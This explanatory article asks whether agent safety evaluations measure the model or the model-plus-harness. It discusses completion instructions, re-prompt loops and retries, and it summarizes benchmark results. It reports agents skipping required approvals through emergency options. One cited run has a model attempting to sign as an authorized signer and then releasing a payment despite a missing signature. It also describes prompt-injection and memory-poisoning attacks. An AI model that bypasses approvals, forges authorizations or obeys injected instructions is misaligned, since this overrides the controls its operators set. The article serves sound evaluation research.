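# Model or Model Plus Harness as the Unit of Analysis in Agent Safety Evaluations

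## What a harness is and how it can make an agent persist

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can act on files, websites and other programs as well as write text. The model is the trained network, a fixed set of numerical weights that turns input text into output text. The harness is the software around it, which supplies prompts, tools, memory and limits and calls the model again after each step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding tools, are harnesses in this sense. Many papers call the same thing a scaffold, and usage is still loose. An engineer at the Russian bank Sber says in *Замыкая круг*, an explainer in the newspaper Коммерсантъ, that any agent with a set of tools could be called a harness. The model and harness together form the agent system, and the files, services, rules and obstacles it acts on are its environment.

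Safety evaluators test whether agent systems break rules, and one behaviour they look for is persistence, which means continuing to work toward a goal after an obstacle or a natural stopping point. People usually want this. A programmer who leaves an agent to fix a bug overnight does not want it to give up at the first failed test. But a persistent agent can also proceed without a required approval or continue past a safety check, and the cause may be the model, the harness, or the combination of the two.

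### One turn of the loop

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office agents that receive gradually riskier requests, represents the whole system as $S = (M, H, E)$, where $M$ is the model, $H$ is the harness and $E$ is the environment. This notation is useful for following a single turn.

At turn $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, which includes which files exist and which approvals are missing. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and the latest observation $o_t$ of the environment. The weights do not change during a run, so anything the harness leaves out of the context has no influence on that turn.

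The model then returns a reply, which may be plain text or may contain a tool call $a_t$, a structured request such as to read a file or run a command. The model cannot carry out the request itself. The harness checks the request against its permissions and either rejects it or carries it out, which may change the environment's state to $s_{t+1}$. The harness then adds the result to the context.

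Last, a rule in the harness decides whether to call the model again. In the simplest version, a reply with a tool call leads to another turn and a reply without one ends the run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule in the open-source project Bisheng, where the loop continues as long as the model's replies end in tool calls. The paper criticizes the lack of any other way for the loop to end. Under this kind of rule, the run continues because the model keeps calling tools. Other harnesses call the model again even after it has stopped. Harness-supplied persistence is continuation that the harness causes, by this or any other means.

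### How a harness keeps an agent going

An agent often persists because of a completion instruction, text given at the start that tells the model to continue until the task is done. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* of April 2025, which contains an early published recommendation to use one, advised developers to put three reminders in every agent prompt. The first, on persistence, asks the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved", and the other two concern planning and using tools instead of guessing. OpenAI reported that the three together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, by close to 20%, but it is unclear how much of that came from the persistence reminder. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than its predecessors, which strengthens the effect of such a reminder.

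The advice has since changed, but not completely. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* repeated nearly the same sentence as a way to get more "eagerness", and paired it with a higher reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much the model reasons. So a harness can also encourage persistence through a setting, without added text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* then warned against carrying over old prompts in full, because earlier models had needed more help staying on track. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November 2026, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI's guide for those models, *Using GPT-6.2*, still offers developers a sample instruction telling the model to "persist until you've completed the task the user asked for".

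The newer guide does add reasons to stop. One sample lets the model stop and ask when the scope changes significantly, when it is "concretely blocked", when the user has a decision to make, or before irreversible or destructive actions. But these reasons and the strongest persistence wording are in different samples, so a developer who copies only that wording gets an exception for destructive steps but none for being blocked.

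A completion instruction acts before anything has gone wrong, whereas a re-prompt is an automatic message that sends the model back to work after it has stopped. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests office agents using both devices in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. Whenever the agent stopped short of the goal, including to wait for an absent colleague, the harness sent it a message to "keep going until you have finished the requested task", up to six times. These messages had to be sent as user messages because some models do not accept system messages mid-conversation, so each one opened with a notice that it did not come from the user. Without that notice, a model could easily read the message as the user insisting or even granting permission.

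With automatic retries, the harness repeats a step when a reply is malformed or a tool fails. This is appropriate after a network timeout but not after a refusal, and the code will treat the two alike unless its programmer separated them. Retries can also run without end. Hou and colleagues scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call models or tools repeatedly with no effective limit. After manual review, they confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects, 17 of which were unbounded retries. In one project, LiteRAG, the code keeps asking the model for a plan until the output parses and passes a check. In an assistant template from NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" in the user's name and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of retries.

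The researchers found these faults by reading code, which shows which loops could run forever but gives little evidence of how often any of them does. The affected projects make up less than 1% of the sample, although the scan could only catch loops that are visible in the source. If an evaluator sees the same action repeated four hundred times in a log, the cause may be a missing line of code rather than the model.

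The usual protection is a step budget, a limit on the number of turns. The common agent frameworks all have one: LangChain and CrewAI cap iterations, LangGraph caps recursion, and OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. A large budget doesn't push the model to persist, but it leaves room for persistence. An agent with ten turns may use them all on the permitted route, while one with five hundred has plenty left to try others, so an evaluation with a small budget can miss persistence that a larger budget would reveal. A step budget also doesn't always limit the whole run. Hou and colleagues point out that a cap on an inner agent doesn't stop an outer loop from repeatedly restarting that agent.

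Some harnesses leave the agent no way to report failure. The prompt behind OpenAI's best GPT-4.1 score on SWE-bench Verified contains the line "NEVER end your turn without having solved the problem". That may do little harm on a benchmark whose bugs all have fixes. But if an agent with the same prompt has a task that is impossible within the rules, no reply can satisfy both the prompt and the rules. Missing tools can have a similar effect. In *Unfinished-Bench*, the approvers are away until the task ends and the agent cannot send requests to colleagues. It can still write a final report, but in the runs with persistence, the harness re-prompts the agent each time it reports that the task is unfinished, up to six times.

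Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its current guidance for Claude models, contains some wording that gives an agent the missing way to stop. A sample prompt for coding agents includes a request that the model tell the user when a task is infeasible instead of working around the difficulty. For agents that must never pay anyone, Anthropic recommends a tool that queues a payment for a person to release, which gives the agent a legitimate last step. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 guide describes a tool that lets the model ask the user a question while continuing any work that does not depend on the answer.

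Finally, many harnesses use compaction, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes as the model summarizing its own past context to keep a long task going. They do this because tool results, reasoning and messages pile up until they reach the limit of what the model can take in, as He (2026) explains in *Context engineering*. After compaction, the agent no longer has whatever the summary omits unless it looks it up again. In Lee and colleagues' setup, the harness keeps the first message, which holds the task, and the model summarizes the earlier conversation. In the runs with persistence, the first message also ended with "See this through to completion — don't stop until it's fully done", so the task and this urging survive every compaction word for word. But a rule that the agent read in a company document is carried over only if the summary includes it.

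Harnesses that compact context may also need extra prompt wording because Claude models sometimes wrap up their work early as the context limit approaches. In its sample prompt for this case, Anthropic tells the model that compaction will make room, and ends with "Never artificially stop any task early regardless of the context remaining." It also tells the model to be as persistent and autonomous as possible, an instruction that applies well beyond running out of context. In a separate sample in the same guidance, Anthropic tells the model not to bypass safety checks when it meets an obstacle. Anthropic leaves it to the developer to combine the two, as OpenAI does with its samples.

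### The same task in two harnesses

An invented example shows how these mechanisms can affect a test result. Suppose a company asks an agent to merge a software change by the evening. The project's guide requires approval from a second engineer. It also describes an emergency option that skips the approval check, but this may be used only during outages, and there is no outage.

On turn 1 the model requests the guide, and the harness returns the text. On turn 2 the model requests the merge and gets an error because one approval is missing. On turn 3 it writes, "I am blocked. The change is ready but needs a second approval." That reply contains no tool call, but this harness has a re-prompt rule, so it sends the model an automatic instruction to continue until the change is merged. On turn 4 the model checks the approvals again and finds nothing new. On turn 5 it reports the block again and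 receives the same automatic message. On turn 6 it writes that the user needs the change today and merges with the emergency option. The harness marks the task complete and ends the run.

If the same model runs with the same random draws in a harness that stops at the first report, turns 1 to 3 are identical. The harness then passes the model's message to the user and ends the run. An evaluator would record a violation for one run and compliance for the other, even though the weights, task and rule are the same.

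The model also contributed to the violation. It chose the emergency option, which the automatic message never mentioned, and a different model might have reported the same block until the re-prompts ran out. Lee and colleagues recorded a similar real run. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. It stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second re-prompt, it released the money through an option that the procedure reserved for re-sending payments the bank had returned. In a version of the task where the user stated the rule directly in the request, the same model withheld the payment through all six re-prompts.

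In the grant run, the model tried to sign under the name of an authorized signer before its first report, and so before any re-prompt. The tool rejected the attempt. A harness that stopped at the first report would have prevented the payment but not the attempted forgery. Even that attempt cannot be attributed to the model alone, because the completion instructions were in place from the start. One run of one task cannot show whether those instructions contributed, but across 12 models the same researchers found more violations with the completion instructions and re-prompts than without them.

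### The terms of the dispute

Three research terms come up in arguments about such results. The first, propensity, is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way under stated conditions, as opposed to whether it can. The grant run shows that Gemma 4 12B can misuse a payment option, but a claim about its propensity would need a rate and a description of the conditions that produced it.

A confound is a factor that varies with the suspected cause and could itself explain the result. Hermes Agent's default system prompt is an example, because it differs by model. Muse Glimmer 30B, from Meta, receives one passage of completion instructions, most models receive two, Gemma 4 receives three, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models receive two plus a block about persisting with tools. Anyone who ranks these models by their behaviour under the default prompt is comparing instructions as well as models.

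A model organism is a model that researchers train or set up to show an unwanted trait so they can study it, much as biologists study a disease in mice. If they build one to pursue goals stubbornly and then test it in a harness that re-prompts it, some of the stubbornness they observe may come from the harness.

The disagreement is over what an evaluation should assess. For Bisconti and colleagues, safety is a property of a model operating through a particular harness in a particular environment. Vladislav Kurenkov, who leads a research group on adaptive agents at the Russian institute AIRI, likewise told Kommersant that tests of unrestricted agents reflect the safety of the whole combination of model, harness, tools and access rights more than the safety of the model. People who hold this view can argue that the source of an agent's persistence makes no difference to deployment risk (the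 chance and severity of harm from an agent system as people actually run it), because nobody connects a bare model to a company's payment tool. The other side is concerned with claims that should hold even if the harness changes, such as that a certain model tends to override rules, or that a model organism really has the trait its makers tried to give it. A test in a single harness that urges the model to keep going cannot support such a claim until someone has separated the model's contribution from the harness's.

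## Deciding whether the claim is about the model or the deployed system

Suppose an evaluator runs the invented merge task 100 times in the harness with re-prompts, and the agent uses the emergency option in 30 runs. That 30% rate could be used to support three different claims, but it supports them to very different degrees. A security lead at the company wants to decide whether to switch the agent on. A researcher wants evidence that this model tends to override rules. A team that trained the model to be stubborn, as a model organism, wants to know whether the training worked.

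The rate can be written as $p(m, h, e)$, the probability that a run of model $m$ in harness $h$ and environment $e$ contains the behaviour in question, here a broken rule. The same setup can end in different ways because models usually choose their words partly at random. The 100 runs give an estimate of $p$ for one combination of model, harness and environment. The letters follow Bisconti and colleagues' notation, except that $e$ here also covers the task the user sets. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula, $B = f(M, S, C)$, in which deployed behaviour depends on the model's weights, the scaffolding and the context of use.

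### Three claims about one rate

The deployment claim is that a particular system is risky. It concerns one model and one harness, the pair the company will actually run, across the environments that pair will meet. If environment $e$ comes up with frequency $w(e)$, and a violation there does harm $s(e)$, then the expected harm per run is

$$R = \sum_e w(e)\, p(m, h, e)\, s(e).$$

Only $e$ varies in this sum. How the same model would behave in some other harness has no bearing on $R$.

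The propensity claim is that a model tends to behave in a certain way. It fixes $m$ but not $h$, because a tendency that disappears when the harness changes can hardly be attributed to the model. The claim therefore needs to specify a set of harnesses and environments and what should hold across them. This could be that the average of $p(m, h, e)$ is high, that the rate is high in every harness, or that the rate is higher than another model's in every harness. One of these conditions can hold without the others. For example, a model that breaks the rule in 60% of runs in one harness and never in nine others has an average rate of 6% and a minimum of zero.

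Readers can't tell from the word "propensity" alone which unit researchers have measured. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define propensities as "the tendencies of models to exhibit particular behaviours", which places them in the model. But *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which builds on their method, allows the subject to be either a language model or an AI agent, and uses system prompts to push the subject up and down the scale. Scale AI describes PropensityBench as a test that puts models under stress, for example by cutting off the agent's resources or reducing oversight, so a score applies to the model under those pressures.

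The training claim is that a particular training run produced a trait. It concerns a difference,

$$\Delta = p(m_1, h, e) - p(m_0, h, e),$$

where $m_1$ is the model after the training and $m_0$ is a suitable control model. The harness and environment must be the same in both terms, or the difference will include their effects too. A high rate for $m_1$ alone is no evidence of a trained trait.

Some invented rates for the merge task show how far the claims can diverge:

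| | Harness that stops at the first report | Harness that re-prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model before the stubbornness training | 1% | 28% |
| Model after the training | 2% | 30% |

If the company runs the trained model with re-prompts, the model breaks the rule in 30% of runs, and the security lead has good reason to worry. The training team has almost no evidence that its training had an effect, since 100 runs per cell could not distinguish a two-point difference from zero. The researcher has found that the model often breaks the rule, but only when software repeatedly prompts it to finish, which is a much narrower propensity than a tendency to override rules.

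### The argument that harness confounds do not matter

People who dismiss the confound usually have the deployment claim in mind. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Harm comes from systems. A model outputs text, and money moves only when something acts on the text.
2. Real agents always run in harnesses.
3. The harness in the test resembles the harness in deployment.
4. So the system's rate is what counts, and for deployment risk it makes no difference how much of that rate the harness causes.

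The second premise is close to true by definition, and the first has broad support. Safety engineers reasoned this way long before language models. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe how engineers assess a self-driving car together with the roads, speed limits and weather it will encounter. They call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" work on frontier models, which concerns dangers beyond any single application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

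Several groups now apply the downstream view to agents. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that encounter malicious instructions during ordinary work, calls safety "a joint property of the model and the harness". *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether planted content can harm a later task, calls the pairing of model and harness "the smallest unit that carries a meaningful safety claim". *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues) concludes that "harness design sets the upper bound of safe deployment".

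None of these researchers concludes that the harness's share of the rate is unimportant. Bai and Zhang and their colleagues deliberately vary the harness to find out how much changes with it. No named author appears to have defended the argument in print in the full form given above.

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that "AI safety questions cannot be asked and answered at the levels of models alone", though it allows for some special cases. The essay is mainly about misuse, and its argument is that a model often lacks the context it would need to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email, for example, can read like any other urgent email because the malicious part is the web page it links to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the argument to apply "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, where a system scores well by unintended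 means.

An agent skipping an approval is closer to an accident than to misuse, and the agent often has the context. In the merge example, the model had read the guide and knew there was no outage. Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for looking beyond the model therefore does not apply in cases like this, although their broader point that safety depends on the setting still does.

### How much depends on the resemblance

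The argument depends mainly on the third premise. If the test used harness $h$ and the company runs $h'$, the evaluator has measured $p(m, h, e)$ but the company is exposed to $p(m, h', e)$. The other premises don't address that difference. For the argument to hold, the two rates must be close for the model in question, which is a stronger condition than the two harnesses looking alike.

The same model can have very different attack success rates in different harnesses. Bai and colleagues gave agents 128 office and software tasks in an isolated test environment, each with a file, message or web page containing an instruction to do something unauthorized. GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's aim in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw harness and 12.6% in Nanobot. They ran every task three times, and the rates varied by only a few points between repetitions. A language model judged the outcomes and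 agreed with fixed checks in about 90% of a sample, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the 42-point gap.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence with a different kind of attack. In their 328 cases, an attacker first gets content into something the harness keeps, such as its memory or a reusable skill file, and a harmless request later brings that content back into use. They score each system from 0 to 100, with more points the earlier it stops the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex CLI. The attacks succeeded in about 17% of scored runs in Claude Code and about 4% in Codex CLI. The researchers ran each case only once, and many cases are variants of the same 79 designs, so the size of the gap is less certain than 328 cases would suggest.

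Both benchmarks measure resistance to attackers rather than persistence when an agent meets an obstacle, and a harness that changes one rate a lot may change the other only a little. But re-prompts and completion instructions act directly on persistence, so there is no obvious reason to expect persistence to be less sensitive to the harness.

Changing the harness can also make almost no difference. Bisconti and colleagues moved some of their gradual-escalation scenarios from their own harness into commercial and open-source ones. GLM 5.1 made the unsafe change in 20.6% of cases in the original harness, 21.8% in Hermes Agent and 23.4% in OpenClaw. GPT-5.3 Codex's rate fell from 23.1% in the original harness to 3.8% in Codex. This drop doesn't necessarily mean the agent was safer, because in Codex it also rarely made the harmless changes that users had asked for. Its score for combining usefulness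 with restraint fell from 68.5% to 0.6%. Similar results across harnesses for one model therefore don't show that the test harness is a good stand-in for others when the model is different.

Two setups with the same product name may not resemble each other either. Zhang and colleagues ran every harness with the most permissive settings it supports for unattended use, so a company that leaves approval prompts switched on runs a different $h$, even if both setups are called Claude Code. Versions also differ between studies. Zhang and colleagues tested version 0.16.0 of Hermes Agent, while Bai and colleagues tested version 0.17.0, and their copies of OpenClaw were several months apart. To resemble each other on persistence, two harnesses would need at least the same completion instructions, re-prompt rule, step budget and way of reporting a block.

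An evaluator can make the premise true by measuring the deployed system. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that companies already do this through usage data and live experiments. They answer that clicks, retention and task completion show whether a system meets its operator's goals, which can leave out what matters for safety. For example, a dashboard of completed tasks would count the emergency merge as a success. In Bai and colleagues' OpenClaw runs, 59% completed the user's task but were unsafe. Every task contained an attack, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, but it does show that a completion rate can miss unsafe behavior.

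The results still support the narrower conclusion that this model, in this harness and in environments like these, breaks the rule at about this rate. That may be all a company needs if it has tested its own production setup. It can decide whether to run that configuration without knowing what share of the rate comes from a re-prompt, so the people who dismiss the confound are right about that decision. The conclusion doesn't extend to a different harness, a later version of the same harness, or the model in general.

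### The case for isolating the model's contribution

Model developers are rarely in that company's position, because one model is used in many harnesses. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments alone, GPT-5.6-Sol runs in Codex CLI, Claude Code and OpenClaw, and its developer cannot test every harness that customers will build. A developer deciding whether to release a model, or a customer choosing between two, needs a result that carries over to harnesses that were not tested. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) warns against taking that result from a single harness. On the harder questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, Claude Opus answered 84% correctly in its best harness and 56% in its worst. The paper describes scores from one harness as "scaffold-conditional point estimates, not model properties". GAIA tests ability, but the same reasoning applies to rates of rule-breaking.

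A company can also change the harness after release without changing the weights. Suppose the company in the merge example removes the re-prompt rule. An evaluator who knows that the rate was 30% with re-prompts and 2% without them can make a reasonable prediction about the new system, and can warn the company in advance that restoring the rule would be dangerous. With only the 30% figure, the evaluator could say little about the new system without another test.

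Vishwarupe and colleagues give the theoretical reason neither kind of result can substitute for the other. They imagine two clinics that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One clinic's software passes the question straight to the model, while the other's makes the model first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. The weights are identical but the behaviour differs, so no test of the model alone could distinguish the two clinics.

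Vishwarupe and colleagues use this to argue against inferring deployed behaviour from model tests, though they still describe the model's properties as "genuine targets of evaluation". The reasoning also works in the other direction. If behaviour depends on model, harness and context together, one observed rate in one harness doesn't show what the model contributed to it. An evaluator who sees only the careful clinic might mistake caution imposed by the software for a property of the model. One who sees only the re-prompting harness might make the same mistake about stubbornness that the loop encouraged.

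The third reason for isolation is that choosing a remedy requires knowing the cause. If the model overrides rules in every harness, its developer may need to retrain it, but if it does so only after several automatic messages, the remedy is to change the loop. Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) makes the related point in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes care.

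An evaluator who mistakes a harness fault for a model fault could choose the wrong remedy, such as retraining the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a large study, compared six models with and without several harnesses on standard safety questions. Measured safety fell by 7.3 points under a "map-reduce" harness, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model and combines the results. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that tracing the calls showed the harness had dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions when it split them up. A version that kept the options recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss.

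Bai and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 released some credentials in OpenClaw but refused to release them in Nanobot. They noticed that harnesses present the source of a message and the agent's authority differently, but they caution that individual runs like these cannot establish a cause. A company that wanted Nanobot's lower failure rate in OpenClaw would therefore not yet know which part of Nanobot to copy.

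A fair objection to this third reason is that containment often doesn't need a diagnosis. The company in the merge example could stop the agent from using the emergency option by removing it from the agent's tools, without first finding out why the agent tried to use it. Bai and colleagues' results give some support to this approach. In OpenClaw, MiniMax M3 explicitly identified a security risk in 97.9% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 31.2%. Bai and colleagues conclude that noticing a danger must be combined with controls that block the unsafe action.

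But this kind of block covers only the route that someone thought to close. An agent that the harness keeps sending back to work may find another. And a developer who retrained the model to give up sooner because of one customer's re-prompt rule could make the model worse for everyone else. So the objection shows that a company can act before it knows the cause, but not that the cause is irrelevant to choosing a permanent fix.

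### No model runs bare

The strongest objection to isolating the model is that nobody can run the weights without some software around them. Even a plain chat needs a chat template, the fixed format that marks where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply begin and end. It also needs a rule for choosing each next word and a limit on length. Each of these is a small harness decision that can change the model's answer. On this view, the model has no rate of its own, $p(m, \varnothing, e)$ with an empty harness, for an evaluator to measure.

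The reply is correct about this, and there is evidence that even the simplest setups are not neutral. *Safety Under Scaffolding* also gave five models the same questions about social bias in two formats, with no agent harness in either. The models gave safe answers 83% of the time when the questions were multiple-choice and 99.2% when they were open-ended. More lenient marking of open answers doesn't seem to explain the gap, because scores on a test of general knowledge moved in the opposite direction and scores on a test of facts about AI hardly moved. Bisconti and colleagues' deliberately minimal harness has only three file tools, but it also includes a running summary of the agent's earlier tool use and a system prompt that tells the model to act as a helpful office assistant.

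The reply is even stronger for persistence. A model that receives one message and returns one response has no opportunity to continue after an obstacle, so every measurement of persistence includes at least a simple loop. An evaluator who removed the harness completely would also remove the behaviour.

An evaluator can isolate the effect of a model without removing the harness, by changing the model and holding everything else fixed. Plant breeders do the same with wheat. A variety's yield always depends on the field, but they can still compare varieties by planting them in the same fields. Comparing $p(m_1, h, e)$ with $p(m_2, h, e)$ likewise shows the effect of changing the model in a given harness, and comparing $p(m, h_1, e)$ with $p(m, h_2, e)$ shows the effect of changing the harness for a given model.

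Zhang and colleagues regard the pairing of model and harness as the smallest meaningful unit, but they also vary each part separately. When they ran six models in Claude Code with the same permissions, tools and cases, scores ranged from 22.7 for MiniMax M2.5 to 58.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a spread of 36 points. Moving GPT-5.6-Sol between two harnesses changed its score by about 23 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers six models and the second only two harnesses. They do show that researchers can treat safety as a property of the pairing and still measure what each part contributes.

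Using the same harness for every model removes a confound from the comparison, but the result may still be specific to that harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-5.6-Sol by 19 points in Claude Code, but Anthropic makes both Sonnet and Claude Code. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, GPT-5.6-Sol scored higher than Sonnet had in Claude Code. An evaluator with only the Claude Code results could soundly compare how the two models perform in Claude Code, but would have weak grounds for a claim about their propensities.

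*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same problem in a test of 15 tasks. Changing one harness setting lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 67% to 40%, and the ranking of three models also depended on the setting. The drop amounts to only four tasks, so the result illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of its size.

The limit is more serious on some tests than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks match across harnesses, with values near 1 meaning close agreement. The estimates run from 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The low estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58. The paper recommends testing the same models in several harnesses when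 the aim is to evaluate the model. If the aim is to evaluate the deployed combination of model and harness, it allows evaluators to treat variation between harnesses as part of the system they are measuring.

Bai and colleagues ran four models in all three of their harnesses, which lets readers check whether a difference between models holds when the harness changes. Kimi K2.6 carried out the attacker's aim more often than MiniMax M3 in every harness: 81% against 31% in OpenClaw, 55% against 27% in Nanobot, and 66% against 15% in Hermes Agent. This reasonably supports the claim that Kimi K2.6 is the more susceptible model, at least across harnesses like these. GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's aim more often than MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent but less often in Nanobot, so a claim about that pair has to name the harness.

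## Choosing the harness to compare against

When an evaluator runs the same model in a second harness to see what the first one contributes, the meaning of any difference depends on the second harness. In the merge example, the drop from 30% to 2% was informative because the second harness had no re-prompts. If the second harness were another vendor's coding tool and the rate were also 30%, the evaluator would learn much less, because both tools may contain the same kind of completion instruction.

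### Minimal, native and expected-use harnesses

A minimal harness has a short system prompt, a few general tools and a simple loop. The usual example is ReAct, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. A study of persistence should use a version without completion instructions or re-prompts. If an agent still uses the emergency option in that version, the harness contributed little to that choice, so the run is better evidence about the model than a run with re-prompts.

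A minimal harness doesn't show the rate that customers will see, though. A low rate in it may also reflect a lack of ability rather than restraint, because an agent that never gets far enough to discover the emergency option can't misuse it. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared four harnesses on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. Two models scored 6 to 9 points lower in the minimal mini-SWE-agent than in the three fuller harnesses. In one of the fuller harnesses, the number of tool calls rose by 131% for one model and 84% for the other.

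A native harness is the one a developer builds for its own models, such as Claude Code for Claude. Testing a model in its native harness shows how it behaves in software that many customers use. But the harness includes any completion instructions the developer wrote, so a high rate there may come from those instructions rather than the model. Comparing models that each run in their own native harness also confounds differences between the models with differences between the harnesses.

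The expected-use harness is the configuration that people will run, with their own permissions, budgets and instructions. It is the right choice for a claim about deployment, but testing with it alone can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

Evaluators also tend to alter such a harness to test it, as Zhang and colleagues did with their permissive settings. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, likewise switched off the approval and sandboxing layers of two vendors' harnesses so that every agent faced the same constraints. That makes sense when comparing coding ability, but in a safety evaluation an approval prompt might be what stops an emergency merge.

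To test a claim about training, researchers can use any one of these harnesses for both the trained model and the control. A propensity claim needs more than one. A minimal and a native harness are a reasonable pair to start with because they tend to produce opposite errors. The minimal harness can hide a tendency by making the model less capable, and the native one can make a tendency seem to exist by encouraging the model to act.

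### What to record

To repeat a run, other researchers need to know more than the harness's name. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personal assistants improve by remembering earlier sessions. One of its harnesses was ZeroClaw, but the runs used a companion Python package instead of the main program, which is written in Rust. Another team testing "ZeroClaw" could therefore be running a different loop.

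Repeating a run doesn't mean reproducing it word for word, and Arjmandi found that none of his three harnesses lets an evaluator fix the random seed. The aim is for a second evaluator to get a similar rate, which requires a record of at least the following:

- the full system prompt, including any passage the harness adds for a particular model, and the exact wording of the task
- the tools, their descriptions and their permissions, including any tool for asking a question or reporting a block
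- the stop rule, meaning every event that can end a run
- the message the harness sends after a text-only reply, if such a reply doesn't end the run, and how many times it can send it
- the retry rule, with the errors that trigger a retry and the maximum number
- the budgets for steps, tokens and time, and whether the model can see them
- context handling: what the harness keeps, cuts or summarizes, and whether the model's earlier reasoning stays in the context
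- the versions of the model and harness, and the model's settings, including defaults that nobody chose

Whether the model can see its budget matters because a warning can make it stop working, just as a re-prompt can keep it going. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, noted that a reminder to submit a solution when the tokens were about to run out caused a late jump in some models' scores. Default settings also matter, and a model's name doesn't reveal them. Xue and colleagues list which model settings they sent and which came from the provider. Their list shows that Claude Opus 4.6 ran with medium reasoning effort, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran with reasoning off.

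Xue and colleagues also recorded their harnesses' stopping and retry rules. They compared the harnesses on the same tasks with one model, MiniMax-M2.7, but kept each harness's own loop.

| Harness | What ends a run | Retries when a call to the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | A final response, 50 iterations or 300 seconds | Up to 3 attempts with growing delays; the streaming layer retries up to twice |
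| nanobot | A final response, 30 iterations or 300 seconds | 3 retries, after 1, 2 and 4 seconds |
| ZeroClaw | A reply without tool calls, a recursion limit of 100 or 300 seconds | None added by the benchmark |
| Agent-Zero | A call to its response tool, or 1,200 seconds | Up to 2 retries, 1.5 seconds apart |

Suppose the agent in the merge example writes "I am blocked" and calls no tool. In ZeroClaw that reply ends the run, and in Hermes and nanobot it ends the run if it counts as a final response. In Agent-Zero the agent is supposed to finish by calling a special tool, so plain text does not meet the listed stop condition and another turn may follow. Any message the harness then sends the model becomes part of the experiment, and an evaluator should record it separately because the table of stopping rules has no column for it.

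The time limits also differ. Xue and colleagues gave Agent-Zero four times as long as the other harnesses because many of its runs timed out at 300 seconds without completing a single task. PAST-Bench scores a timed-out run as zero, which is reasonable for a test of ability. If a safety evaluator counted timed-out runs as compliance, the harness with the shortest limit could look the safest.

### Specialised harnesses do not always score higher

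Developers put a lot of work into native harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, so one might expect these to get the most out of a model. METR uses two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, for most of its measurements, and readers have asked whether Claude Code and Codex would do much better. Triframe is the more elaborate of the two. Before each action, an adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated one.

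In February 2026 METR compared harnesses on two models using the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent has an estimated 50% chance of completing. METR gauged the uncertainty with bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. The GPT-5 result leans towards Triframe, but METR does not regard either difference as statistically significant.

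METR checked some obvious ways the test could have been unfair. It rescored some correct answers from the developers' harnesses that the scoring code had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks. It also raised the budget for Opus in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. Some bias remains because METR seems to have compared Claude Code and Codex with the better of its own two harnesses for each model, according to preliminary measurements. The two non-significant results can't show that the harnesses are equally good, but they make a large advantage for the developers' harnesses on these tasks unlikely.

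METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a result in the same direction. METR estimated a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in its own harness, although the two sets of tasks were not identical.

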